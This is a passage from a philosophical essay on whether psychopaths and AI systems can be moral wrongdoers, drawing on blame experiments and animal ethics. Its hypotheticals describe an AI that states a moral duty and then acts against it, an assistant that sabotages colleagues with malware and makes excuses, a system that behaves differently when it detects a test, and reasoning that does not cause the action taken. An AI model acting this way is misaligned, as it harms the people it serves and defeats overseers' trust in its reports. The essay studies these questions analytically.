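Levy compares the robber to an anthropologist who knows all the rules of the community she is studying but doesn't think they bind her. (Levy asks us to ignore the fact that she would still avoid upsetting her hosts.) The robber sees all morality this way. If he lived in a slave-owning society and didn't bother to join the hunt for an escaped slave, he would break a local rule but would not defy any genuine moral reason. From his point of view, when he breaks the shopkeeper's arm, he is likewise just breaking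 a rule that other people take seriously.

Some evidence suggests that real psychopaths know moral rules in roughly this way. Levy discusses an experiment in which Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to identify which ones. Those high in psychopathy did as well as the others. Levy objects that the experimenters had asked what *most people* would think, which an anthropologist could also answer. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, by Sinnott-Armstrong, describes later work in which he and his colleagues measured reactions that take less than a second and are hard to fake. Words such as "murder" prompted an automatic negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy, but little or none in those high in it. The latter still responded normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with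 morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. This supports Levy, though a missing gut reaction does not prove that someone cannot see a reason.

Levy's comparison leaves out one difference between the two broken rules. The robber knows the shopkeeper is in pain. Finlay describes a view on which this is enough to make him morally responsible. On that view, a person is responsible if he intentionally does something wrong, knows the facts that make it wrong, has no false belief that would excuse him, and isn't moved by those facts. The robber knows what pain is, unlike Arpaly's cats, which have no idea of property. But he cannot conceive of pain's moral importance, and much of the disagreement is about whether he needs to grasp that importance or only what pain is.

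Levy also argues that many psychopaths do not understand what a person is. Persons have plans that stretch over years, and killing or injuring them interrupts those plans. Some psychopaths have trouble imagining their future or reliving their past, so they may not understand what they take from their victims. One prisoner intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, with no qualifications for any of them. Another said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Levy concludes that such people can intend to cause distress, but not the special harm that only a person can suffer. He accepts that this argument may not excuse the psychopaths who plan well, and it would not excuse any other agent that understood people's plans in detail and wrecked them anyway.

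### Wronging without blame

Even if the robber is not to blame, he might still have wronged the shopkeeper. Suppose a pharmacist gives a customer the wrong pills because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. He had a duty to give her the pills her doctor prescribed, and he didn't, but nobody could reasonably blame him. Many people would say he wronged her blamelessly. Darwall's account allows this, because it requires only that breaking the duty *without excuse* would warrant her resentment, and the pharmacist has an excuse.

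The robber's case is harder, because his incapacity may mean that he never had the duty, not just that he is excused for a single lapse. If he could never recognise the shopkeeper's demand as legitimate, then on Darwall's account he owes her no more than a wolf would. He has harmed her without wronging her, which she would probably find hard to believe.

The robber can still do what the duty requires. He can leave her arm alone, and would have done so to avoid arrest, though he can't do so *because* he owes it to her. He wronged her if having a duty takes only the ability to comply with it, but not if it also takes the ability to comply for the right reason. Baxter (2017) argues that moral reasons apply to psychopaths' choices in a way they don't apply to animals' choices, even though psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on some of them and resentment is inappropriate. If these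 reasons include duties to particular people, the robber can wrong the shopkeeper without being to blame.

Whether the robber wrongs the shopkeeper might also depend on what kind of being he is. If human nature links wrongdoer and victim, as Thompson's Aristotelians think, he could wrong her despite his incapacity, because his species normally has the ability he lacks. On this view, a Martian with the same incapacity would have no such link to her, so it would not wrong her even if it did the same thing with the same thoughts.

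Even if the robber were blameless, it would still matter to the victim whether he had wronged her or only harmed her. She would gain little by demanding a sincere apology. But she could say that he had violated her rights, which nobody says of a falling tree, and she might have a claim on him to repair the harm.

### What each view requires

We can apply these views to an agent by asking what it is able to do. None of them clearly requires the agent to have feelings. Even Shoemaker, who is the most likely to require them, also allows a kind of empathy that consists in seeing reasons from another person's point of view.

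| Whose view | What is in question | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | Whether we may resent it | Foresee how its acts affect others, weigh reasons of many kinds, and act on its judgments about them |
| Watson | Whether it is cruel | Do all this, share a social life with others, and endorse the harm it does |
| Watson | Whether it is accountable | Also understand moral demands and respond to them as one party to a moral relationship |
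| Shoemaker | Whether it is accountable | See reasons from another's point of view or feel what the other feels, and so acknowledge what it has done |
| Nelkin | Whether it is cruel or blameworthy at all | See others' interests as reasons in themselves, even if it fails to do so this time |
| Levy | Whether it is fully blameworthy | Control what it does, grasp the moral reason against it, and understand what it is to be a person with plans |
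| Finlay | Whether it is morally responsible | Act intentionally, knowing the facts that make the act wrong and with no false belief that would excuse it |
| Darwall | Whether it can owe anyone a duty | Recognise another's demand as legitimate |

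## Whether an AI could be the wrongdoer

The robber who broke the shopkeeper's arm knows what pain is like because he has felt it. An AI may never have felt anything, and some philosophers think that would rule it out as a wrongdoer, whatever else it can do. Others think that a wrongdoer needs only certain abilities to reason and act, and that an AI could have these without any feelings.

### No wrongdoing without feeling

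In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that only sentient beings can be moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences, so it might complain about the cold without feeling cold. Véliz thinks that zombies could not be moral agents, and that algorithms cannot be either because they also lack experiences.

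Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. A moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But Véliz thinks a being that has never felt any pleasure or pain cannot understand what it means to hurt somebody. Its "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

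Véliz adds, following Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, so a being without feelings would also lack moral motivation. This part of the argument is weaker, because a machine that can turn the Earth into paperclip factories without feeling anything could presumably step off people's feet the same way. Véliz would reply that such a machine doesn't really value paperclips and is only doing what its makers built it to do. But whatever makes it produce paperclips could also make it protect people, so the argument depends mainly on the claim about understanding.

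Some of the examples are out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only reprogram it. People now argue language models out of one plan and into another every day. This doesn't refute the main argument, however, since a zombie would be just as easy to persuade.

Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, the companies that design and sell them will escape blame and become reckless. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines, but it isn't evidence that they can't do wrong. Blaming one party also doesn't always excuse another. For example, someone who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer is guilty too.

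### Reasons without feelings

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to companies. People hold an oil company responsible for a spill, even though the company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. In List's view, an agent can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options morally, and controls which one it takes. An AI could in principle meet these conditions without being conscious. The comparison is imperfect because a company has conscious members, and its understanding of pain may depend on theirs.

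Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, considers an agent with no consciousness anywhere in it. Semler argues that it could still have the four main abilities that moral agency requires:

- *It could act intentionally.* This takes beliefs, desires and intentions, which need not feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without having any particular experience.
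- *It could have moral concepts.* It would not know how pain feels from the inside, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad.
- *It could respond to moral reasons.* It could notice that a shorter route would injure a bystander, count this against taking the route, and go the long way round.
- *It could understand morality.* It could explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

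Véliz would object most strongly to the last of these. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz can answer that these people have at least felt pain themselves. Semler admits that no existing being understands morality without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative, but asks why a little experience of pain should matter so much.

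Perhaps a being that had never felt anything would have to take it on trust that pain is bad, but believing it on trust might be enough to give the being duties. Similarly, a colour-blind driver who can't see that a traffic light is red can still know he has to stop because the top lamp is lit.

Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. It seems reasonable to hold this zombie responsible. But it is very different from the paperclip machine, because it responds to moral reasons, though only after the harm. Semler's argument suggests that a lack of consciousness would not prevent an AI from doing wrong, but it leaves open whether an AI that never responds to moral reasons could do wrong.

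In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler discusses "Indifference", the thesis that there is never any reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one for making a moral decision. This is neutrality in Lillehammer's terms, not a failure to care about people. Semler rejects the thesis because felt emotions and being a moral patient matter in some relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. A machine might therefore be a moral agent and still be the wrong choice for some jobs.

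### Substitutes for feeling

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI without feelings could be a person. They adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's account, on which a person is able to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue an idea of what makes life go well. A sense of justice is close to what Watson and Nelkin require of a wrongdoer, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are not writing about blame.

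For Rawls, having a sense of justice means acting *from* principles of justice, not merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the difference depends on what the agent would do if circumstances changed, rather than on sincere feeling. Somebody committed to fair rules will keep obeying them after he gains power over others, unlike somebody who obeys them only while they suit him. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat concern for others in the same way. In humans it usually involves affection, but in a machine, a firm disposition to give weight to other people's flourishing could play the same role.

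They suggest testing an AI by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it sticks to its principles in both positions. They concede that a sophisticated system might notice the test and behave differently.

But reliability may not be enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that the disposition might come from training, from written principles, or from a component that monitors the AI and blocks forbidden actions. If a policeman followed a robber everywhere, the robber would also obey the law reliably, but not because he cared about justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that the blocking component is part of the AI, as a conscience is part of a person. But they would then be conceding that it matters where the good behaviour comes from.

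Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems are persons, and they expect developers would have to create artificial persons deliberately. An AI that gave people's interests no weight would not be acting from a sense of justice. It might still have the capacity for one, as an unjust human does, and we might be unable to tell whether it did from its conduct alone.

### An AI that knows better

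Suppose that during the drought an engineer asks the reservoir AI whether it would be right to cut off the hill village. It replies that several people would probably die, that their lives matter more than the cost of pumping, and that the company owes them water because they have no other supply. When the engineer asks about a village with a half-full well, it adjusts its argument sensibly. Then it stops the pumps to the hill village, because only cost affects what it does.

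Current AI systems could easily write the reply. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, the best language models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, and can pick out what matters morally in unfamiliar cases. They cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which the models reasoned about morality at least as well as people when the morally important features of a case were clear, but worse when they were not.

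The reply makes it harder to excuse the AI as ignorant. The blind AI in the valley could say that it didn't know anyone lived there, and the dismissive AI that it sincerely thought people didn't matter. If the reservoir AI believes what it wrote, it has neither excuse. On the view Finlay describes, it is responsible, because it knew the facts that made its act wrong and they did not move it. Talbert's argument for resenting the robber probably applies to it too. Its only remaining excuse is that it *could not* act on what it knew, which is the excuse at the centre of the debate about psychopaths.

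But the AI may not understand what it wrote. Like Levy's anthropologist, it might only be reporting what people say about right and wrong. Testing it on new cases helps to rule out recitation. The philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Semler uses, holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. The reservoir AI passes this test, but a good anthropologist would too. The test can show that the AI is able to explain and apply moral ideas, but not that it sees any duty as binding on itself.

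The AI's reply might also be unconnected to what it does. A company's press office can write movingly about safety while its accountants cut the safety budget. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research showing that the reasoning a language model writes down does not always cause the action it then takes. If the reservoir AI's moral reasoning has no effect on the pumps, it is poor evidence that the part controlling the pumps understands anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are hopeful that researchers can settle such questions by examining a model's internals. If researchers can tell when a model is not acting for the reason it gives, they should also be able to tell when it is.

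A more basic doubt is whether the AI has any beliefs at all. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so do not act intentionally. Semler also judged that they had only minimal moral competence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this weakens the judgment about competence more than the argument about beliefs, because better moral reasoning does not settle what it takes to believe something.

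Semler distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from those that can also be blamed for it. To act wrongly, an agent must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. To be blameworthy, it must also be able to respond to moral reasons and understand morality. A lion can't act wrongly, because it has no idea of right and wrong. Semler thinks that psychopaths, as many people describe them, can act wrongly but are not to blame. If the reservoir AI has beliefs and goals, it may be in the same position. It would then be wrong for the AI to cut off the village, and it would wrong the villagers if it owed them the water, but nobody could fairly blame it.

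Semler thinks it would be unfair to hold an agent to moral standards if it had no concepts for understanding them. It may seem just as unfair to hold it to standards that it can describe but can never act on. Semler points out that we sincerely say a child did wrong when she punched a classmate, even though we don't hold her fully responsible. But a child can sometimes stop herself because punching would hurt her classmate. If moral reasons could never affect what the AI did, then however well it wrote, it would be more like the lion in this respect.

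Oddly, on views like Nelkin's, an AI that could never care about people may be less of a wrongdoer than one that cares about them a little. On these views, the case for calling an AI a wrongdoer is strongest if people's needs sometimes motivate it, for example if it once kept the pumps running at a loss to save a life. But an AI like that would not be completely indifferent. Talbert's view avoids this consequence because it does not require that the agent could have cared.

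### Whom people blame

Many people are willing to blame machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) cite experiments by Malle and colleagues in which about 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming them. Stuart and Kneer also ran their own experiment on 513 people in the United States. Each participant read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was hurt.

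Participants thought that Jarvis's action was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot, though they blamed the robot slightly less than the other two. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their ratings of wrongness and of blame, after allowing for the other factors.

When the story said that the robot, Jarvis, knew about the pollution, participants agreed that it knew, and they were unwilling to weaken this to "knew", in inverted commas, when Stuart and Kneer gave them the option. On average, they did not think that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, even when it knew this would happen. So they were willing to condemn a robot for taking a known risk without thinking it malicious.

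Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people are reluctant to excuse the humans responsible. But the evidence is thin. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Participants also rated only the robot, Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show whether blaming a robot makes people blame its makers less.

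*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports another experiment with a similar story, which tested whether people blame an AI because they think it has a guilty mind. The more sophisticated the AI seemed, the more knowledge and similar mental states people ascribed to it, and the more they blamed it.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour affects people's opinion of other AIs. The researchers told 684 people about an assistant called Ezal, who was either human or artificial. In one version, Ezal deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, Ezal installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely AIs or humans in general were to do various bad things. The artificial Ezal's misconduct raised the average rating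 for AIs from 2.5 to 3.6. The human Ezal's misconduct made almost no difference to the rating for humans, which was 4.1 without it and 4.2 with it.

This is the double standard of the title, but even after reading about a bad AI, people expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs. In an earlier study of 720 people, Manoli and colleagues asked about narrower groups, chatbot assistants and human assistants, and found that one assistant's misconduct damaged its group's reputation to a similar degree in both cases. Judging many AIs by one can also be fair, since they may be copies of the same model. The ratings also measure what people expect, which is different from blame. A driver whose brakes fail may distrust every car of that make without thinking his car did anything wrong.

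None of these experiments can show that an AI is a moral agent. Stuart and Kneer told participants that the robot makes its own decisions and, in half the versions of the story, that it knows about the pollution, so participants had to assume some of what philosophers dispute. Stuart and Kneer also suggest that people may be making a mistake. Treating a machine as though it had beliefs and desires is often the easiest way to predict what it will do, and people may then blame it as if it really had them.

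The experiments show that many people find it natural to call a robot's action wrong. A philosopher who thinks this makes no sense has to explain why people say it. The findings also give companies and courts some idea of how the public will react when an AI harms someone.

### When the AI is only a threat

If the sceptics are right and the AI is not a moral agent, it might still kill people, but it would be a *non-responsible threat*, something that endangers people without being morally responsible for it.

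Philosophers disagree about whether you may save yourself by killing a human being who is not responsible for the threat he poses. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above the terrace where you are sunbathing. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself only by moving your awning so that he bounces off it and falls to his death. Thomson thought you may do this because the man, though blameless, will otherwise violate your right not to be killed.

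Michael Otsuka disagreed, arguing that a man who has been pushed has no more control over where he lands than a falling stone, and a stone cannot violate anyone's rights. Otsuka thought the man was morally in the same position as an innocent bystander, whom you may not kill to save yourself.

Jeff McMahan argued that people lose their protection against defensive killing only if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, though they need not be to blame for it. A careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian bears some responsibility, because he chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes go out of control. The falling man made no such choice, so on McMahan's account he keeps his right not to be killed.

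All three were asking what we owe a person who threatens us. If an AI is not a moral patient, we owe it nothing, and the dispute does not arise. We may destroy it as we would blow up a boulder about to roll onto a village. We still have to consider anyone else we might hurt. Cutting the power to stop the AI, for example, might also stop the ventilators in a hospital.

The dispute would matter if the AI were a moral patient but not a moral agent, as most people think animals are. Thomson's view would then support destroying it in self-defence. Otsuka's and McMahan's arguments would make it harder to justify killing it to save a single person, at least if its moral status were as high as a human's. But someone who accepts those arguments can still think that killing one innocent being to save thousands of people is the lesser evil. Switching the AI off and keeping a copy might also be possible,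 and could be closer to putting it to sleep than to killing it.

On McMahan's account, self-defence against an AI that is a moral patient would be easier to justify if the AI were also responsible for the threat. Whether an AI is a moral agent therefore affects our right to defend ourselves mainly if it is also a moral patient.

### What people could still do

Most of the case for protecting people from a dangerous AI does not depend on whether it can wrong them. The villagers' deaths are just as bad for them and their families if the AI is blameless. People can test an AI, limit its powers or refuse to build it without first deciding whether it can be a wrongdoer, just as engineers build flood defences without blaming the river.

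Acting early against an AI might even be easier to justify if the AI were neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. The police can't normally lock a man up just because he seems likely to kill someone, since he has rights and may yet decide not to. Such an AI would have no such rights, so if its owners suspected it was dangerous, they could switch it off, just as they could empty a reservoir whose dam had started to crack.

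People would have to take what Strawson called the objective attitude to the AI itself. They could not punish it in the sense of giving it what it deserved. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre. But the threat of being switched off might still influence an AI that planned ahead, just as the sight of a policeman can deter a robber.

The AI also could not bind itself by a promise. If it told the villagers that it would never cut off their water, its words would be useful only as evidence of what it would do. If it later stopped the pumps, the villagers could not complain that it had wronged them by breaking its word, though they might well have a complaint against an engineer who had told them they could rely on it.

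## How arguments about animals carry over to humans and to AI

People often explain the danger from a powerful AI by saying that it may treat us as we treat ants or pigs. This comparison can be a prediction about what an AI will do. It can be an accusation that people who eat meat are inconsistent when they expect mercy from an AI. It can also be the start of a moral argument that if an animal's suffering gives us a reason not to hurt it, our suffering gives an AI a reason not to hurt us. The prediction could come true even if the accusation is unfair, and the moral argument could be sound even if no AI acted on it.

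### The anthill and the slaughterhouse

The physicist Stephen Hawking popularized the comparison with ants in an online question-and-answer session that UPI (2015) reported on 8 October. A teacher asked him what she should tell her students about AI, and he replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. You probably don't hate ants, he said, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position. In the same session, according to Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*, he imagined machines whose intelligence exceeded ours by more than ours exceeds a snail's.

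Versions of the anthill story differ on whether the engineer notices the ants. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark has you discover the anthill just before you turn the water on. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers "don't care or even notice". Tegmark's engineer resembles the watchful AI in the valley, which knows about the inhabitants and goes ahead anyway. An engineer who never noticed the anthill might have moved it if told about it.

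The anthill story shows how a powerful agent could do terrible harm without malice, but not how likely this is. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, warns against reading human traits such as hostility into machines. Using the engineer at the dam to predict an AI's behavior could make the same mistake, because she is human too. We can guess what she will do because we know that people want electricity and seldom care about ants, but we can't infer from either fact what an AI will want.

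Farm animals fit some of the stories about AI better than ants do, because a pig is useful, like the atoms in Yudkowsky's remark, while an anthill is only in the way. A farmer who plans to sell a pig also watches its weight and health closely. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every human being and about 1.85% more than the year before. The total excludes fish, which the UN counts by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that the UN's figures also exclude animals that die of disease or accidents before they reach the slaughterhouse.

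Most people who eat these animals know that animals can feel pain. In a 2025 essay on the moral status of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls talking to many people about eating meat and very often hearing that it was wrong but they did it anyway. This should worry anyone who hopes that an AI would treat us well just because it understood morality.

Humans do protect some animals, however. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, points out that British researchers need a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, and must show that they have weighed its harms against its benefits. Laboratory mice have this protection because enough people came to care about them. If human behaviour is any guide, how a stronger party treats a weaker one depends heavily on what the stronger party cares about, and nobody can infer that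 from its strength.

### A moral argument for sparing people

The moral argument has two premises and a modest conclusion:

1. The interests of a sentient being give every moral agent some reason not to harm it.
2. Human beings are sentient.
3. Therefore a powerful AI, if it is a moral agent, has some reason not to harm human beings.

The argument applies only if the AI is a moral agent. Even then, it does not settle whether other reasons outweigh the one it identifies, or whether the AI will act on that reason. The reservoir AI, for example, may have had an excellent reason to keep pumping but stopped anyway.

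Animals are a good test of the argument's first premise. Suppose you stack some pebbles into a little pyramid and Bostrom kicks it over. He says he may have wronged you, but not the pyramid. Now suppose you dislike dogs and let him kick your dog. He hasn't wronged you, but he has done something wrong, because he has harmed the dog. The obvious explanation is that the dog can suffer and the pebbles can't. That explanation doesn't depend on the dog's species or intelligence. It also doesn't depend on the kicker being human, which makes it tempting to extend the premise from humans to every moral agent.

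The argument works only if the AI also believes the second premise. No sane person doubts that humans feel pain, but an AI might. Long and colleagues cite evidence that people become less willing to attribute a mind to a being when they think about the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. An AI that understood every neuron in the human brain might make the same mistake about us. Carlsmith imagines aliens who display you to a jeering crowd, dangle you under buckets of acid, and announce that you are only a clever toy. You would know that they were wrong, but it is hard to say how you could convince them, since they would expect a clever toy to plead for its life.

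### Testing the first premise

Peter Singer gave the premise its best-known defence in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argues that a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it would suffer, while a stone has no interests at all. Similar interests, in his view, deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, and discounting pain because a pig feels it is a prejudice like racism.

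It is less clear that Singer's view gives *every* moral agent a reason. In *Practical Ethics*, he conceded that no answer to the question "Why act morally?" would give everybody overwhelming reasons to do so. He was more confident in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), where he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that reason alone is enough to see that one individual's good matters no more than another's. If that is right, a superintelligence should be able to see it at least as well as we can.

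Even an AI convinced by Singer's utilitarianism might be dangerous to people, because it could calculate that painlessly replacing them with happier beings would increase the total happiness in the world. Singer has tried to resist this conclusion for beings who want to go on living, but not every utilitarian does. The argument would not justify an AI that turned people into paperclips, since paperclips cannot feel happiness.

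Tom Regan blamed utilitarianism, which he said treats individuals as mere containers for pleasure and pain. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that a being has rights if it is the "subject of a life", meaning that it has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future, and that its life can go well or badly for it. He was confident that this covers normal mammals at least a year old, and he gave other animals and human babies the benefit of the doubt. All such beings have equal value in themselves, and no moral agent may treat them merely as a resource. On this view, an AI that could have duties would violate people's rights by using them as raw material, however much good came of it.

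Regan relied partly on the *argument from marginal cases*. Any ability that all animals lack, such as language or moral reasoning, is one that babies and some severely disabled adults also lack. So if these people have rights, lacking such an ability cannot be what deprives animals of rights. Human readers find this hard to dismiss because nearly all of them believe that babies have rights. An AI with no prior belief about babies could dismiss it, since it could consistently deny rights to both babies and animals.

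Christine Korsgaard's argument is more promising here because it starts from something the agent is committed to. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she observes that people who pursue what is good for them treat it as worth pursuing and as something others have reason to respect. If you take a pill for a headache, you expect others not to hide the bottle. Korsgaard thinks you make this claim on others on behalf of yourself as a creature for whom things can be good or bad, and not only as a rational being. Other animals are also such creatures, so you can't consistently deny that what is good for them matters.

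But an AI might pursue a goal, as the paperclip machine pursues paperclips, without anything being good or bad for it. If so, it makes no claim on its own behalf that it would have to extend to us, and this part of Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to it. Humans could still appeal to Kant's older argument that every rational being must respect every other, which covers adult humans well but leaves out animals.

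Peter Carruthers rejects the first premise. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he defends a form of *contractualism*, on which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another. He argues that animals can't take part in such an agreement, so we owe them nothing directly. Carruthers imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good with her cat and, out of boredom, uses it as a dartboard. He thinks this is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, not because the cat has a right against her.

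Carruthers can still hold that a rational AI would owe something to people, because they are rational agents too. His theory has more trouble with babies, who are not yet rational agents. He argues that any rule denying rights to some humans would invite abuse, because there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, and that people care too much about their children to live with such a rule. An AI that could measure exactly how rational everyone was might not be tempted to abuse the rule. But parents would still never agree to it, so an AI looking for rules that human adults could accept would have to protect their children.

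What an AI would owe people depends on why it would look for such rules. Carruthers follows philosophers who ask what people would agree to if they reasoned fairly. Thomas Hobbes saw the agreement as a bargain that each side makes for its own advantage. On Hobbes's version, a very powerful AI would owe people nothing unless they could help or harm it.

Many people hold none of these theories and simply think that humans should put humans first, as parents put their own children first. Bernard Williams defended something like this in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought the right question for a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" This loyalty may well be defensible, but it wouldn't protect us from an AI, which isn't human and might favor its own side.

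| Basis for protection | Whom it covers | What would bind an AI to it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's equal consideration | Every sentient being | It can see that everyone's good matters equally |
| Regan's rights | Humans, other mammals and probably many other animals | It is a moral agent, and they have rights |
| Korsgaard's fellow creatures | Humans and other animals | It claims that its own good matters |
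| Carruthers's contract | Rational agents and, because of them, babies | It wants rules that other rational agents could accept |
| Loyalty to one's species | Humans, against other humans | Nothing |

People who want an AI to spare humanity don't have to persuade it to accept animal rights. An AI that agreed with Carruthers would respect people and might farm pigs for them. An AI that agreed with Singer would also spare people in most circumstances, but it might close slaughterhouses by force, because it would give full weight to the interests of humans and of the some 88 billion animals slaughtered each year. Some people would welcome this, and others would think the AI had turned against them.

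### Whether people who ignore animals can complain

Suppose the AI floods a town to make a reservoir, driving out a man who has eaten chicken every day of his life. He says the AI has wronged him. Someone replies that he never thought about the chickens.

This answer might contradict his view that it is all right to kill chickens, depending on why he holds that view. If he thinks that cleverer beings may do as they like with stupider ones, he has no complaint against a superintelligence that follows the same principle. But he might agree with Carruthers that chickens lack rights because they can't reason about how to treat each other. He can reason about this, so his view doesn't permit the AI to flood his house. (Whether a superintelligence could point to some still higher ability that he lacked is a further question.) The charge of inconsistency is useful because it makes people say which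 principle they hold, but only some of them turn out to be inconsistent.

Or the answer might mean that the chicken-eater has no *standing* to complain. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that silencing a critic with "You do it too" can discredit the critic without showing that the act was right. If a burglar's own house is burgled, his neighbours may laugh at his indignation, but the second burglar still had no right to take his television. The chicken-eater may likewise have to complain with some embarrassment, but someone who has never harmed an animal can make the same complaint on his behalf without embarrassment.

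Geras's "contract of mutual indifference" goes further, because it implies that people who don't help others lose their own claim to be helped. Geras was thinking of those who stood by during the Holocaust, and he listed atrocities in Bosnia to show that people were still standing by, according to The Jewish Chronicle. *Decent people, indecent choices*, a review in Times Higher Education, describes people who stand by as morally on their own.

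Cowling disputes some of the history behind this, arguing that Germans kept treating Jews decently until the threat of prosecution by the Gestapo frightened them into stopping. If so, many of them were intimidated rather than indifferent. But he accepts that very large numbers of people today are indifferent to poverty and to gross abuses of human rights. According to Cowling, Geras's solution was to assert a duty to bring aid, so that people would no longer live as if they had signed such a contract.

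Geras wrote about how humans treat one another, but someone might extend his idea to animals. A pig on its way to slaughter is in acute danger, and nearly everyone leaves it to die. If doing so forfeits our own claim to be helped, then an AI that watched a comet approach the Earth and did nothing would owe us no explanation.

Even if we accept this, it covers very little of what people fear from AI, because Geras's contract is about *aid*. A man who never helps anybody may have no right to be rescued, but he still has a right not to be pushed into the river. An AI that floods his town or takes his atoms is actively harming him. To excuse it, we would need the much harsher principle that people who harm others, or pay somebody else to do it, lose their protection against harm. Few people would apply this principle even to the chicken-eater, let alone to a farmer's daughter who has never had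 any other kind of meal.

The contract also can't bind people who have never refused to help anyone, such as newborn babies. About two billion people are under fifteen, and many others are too ill or too poor to have had much choice about what they ate. Vegans have gone out of their way to help. None of these people has forfeited anything, and an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. It would also kill the pigs. The paperclip machine would kill for raw material, not to punish anyone for factory farming, so we can't justify the killing as punishment.

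### If some AI systems are moral patients

So far people have been in the position of the ants, but they may one day be the engineers if some AI systems turn out to be moral patients. Long and colleagues argue that there is a "realistic possibility" of this by about 2035 and describe two ways it could happen.

One way to be a moral patient is through consciousness. Sentient beings are widely accepted as moral patients, because pain and pleasure matter directly to whoever feels them. Some philosophers think that any conscious experience is enough, even one that feels neither good nor bad, though this is more controversial. A being that passively saw colours, without enjoying them or wanting anything, might not have a life that could go well or badly. An AI could be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of. According to one leading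 theory, consciousness depends on a *global workspace*, which makes information from many specialised processes available to all of them at once. If the theory is true, engineers could make an AI conscious by building such a workspace, perhaps without meaning to.

The other way is through agency. On this view, a being can matter morally because it sets goals and pursues them based on something like beliefs and desires, whether or not it feels anything. Long and colleagues suggest that one might be less confident that agency is enough to make something a moral patient, but more confident that AI systems will soon have it. An uncomfortable consequence is that the paperclip machine, a formidable agent, might be a moral patient too. We would then have some reason to regret frustrating its plans, but not nearly enough reason to let it carry them out.

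Each route depends on a claim about morality and a claim about machines, and either could be false. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Long and colleagues quote, thinks that conscious AI is far off and may be impossible, but that dismissing the possibility would be unwise.

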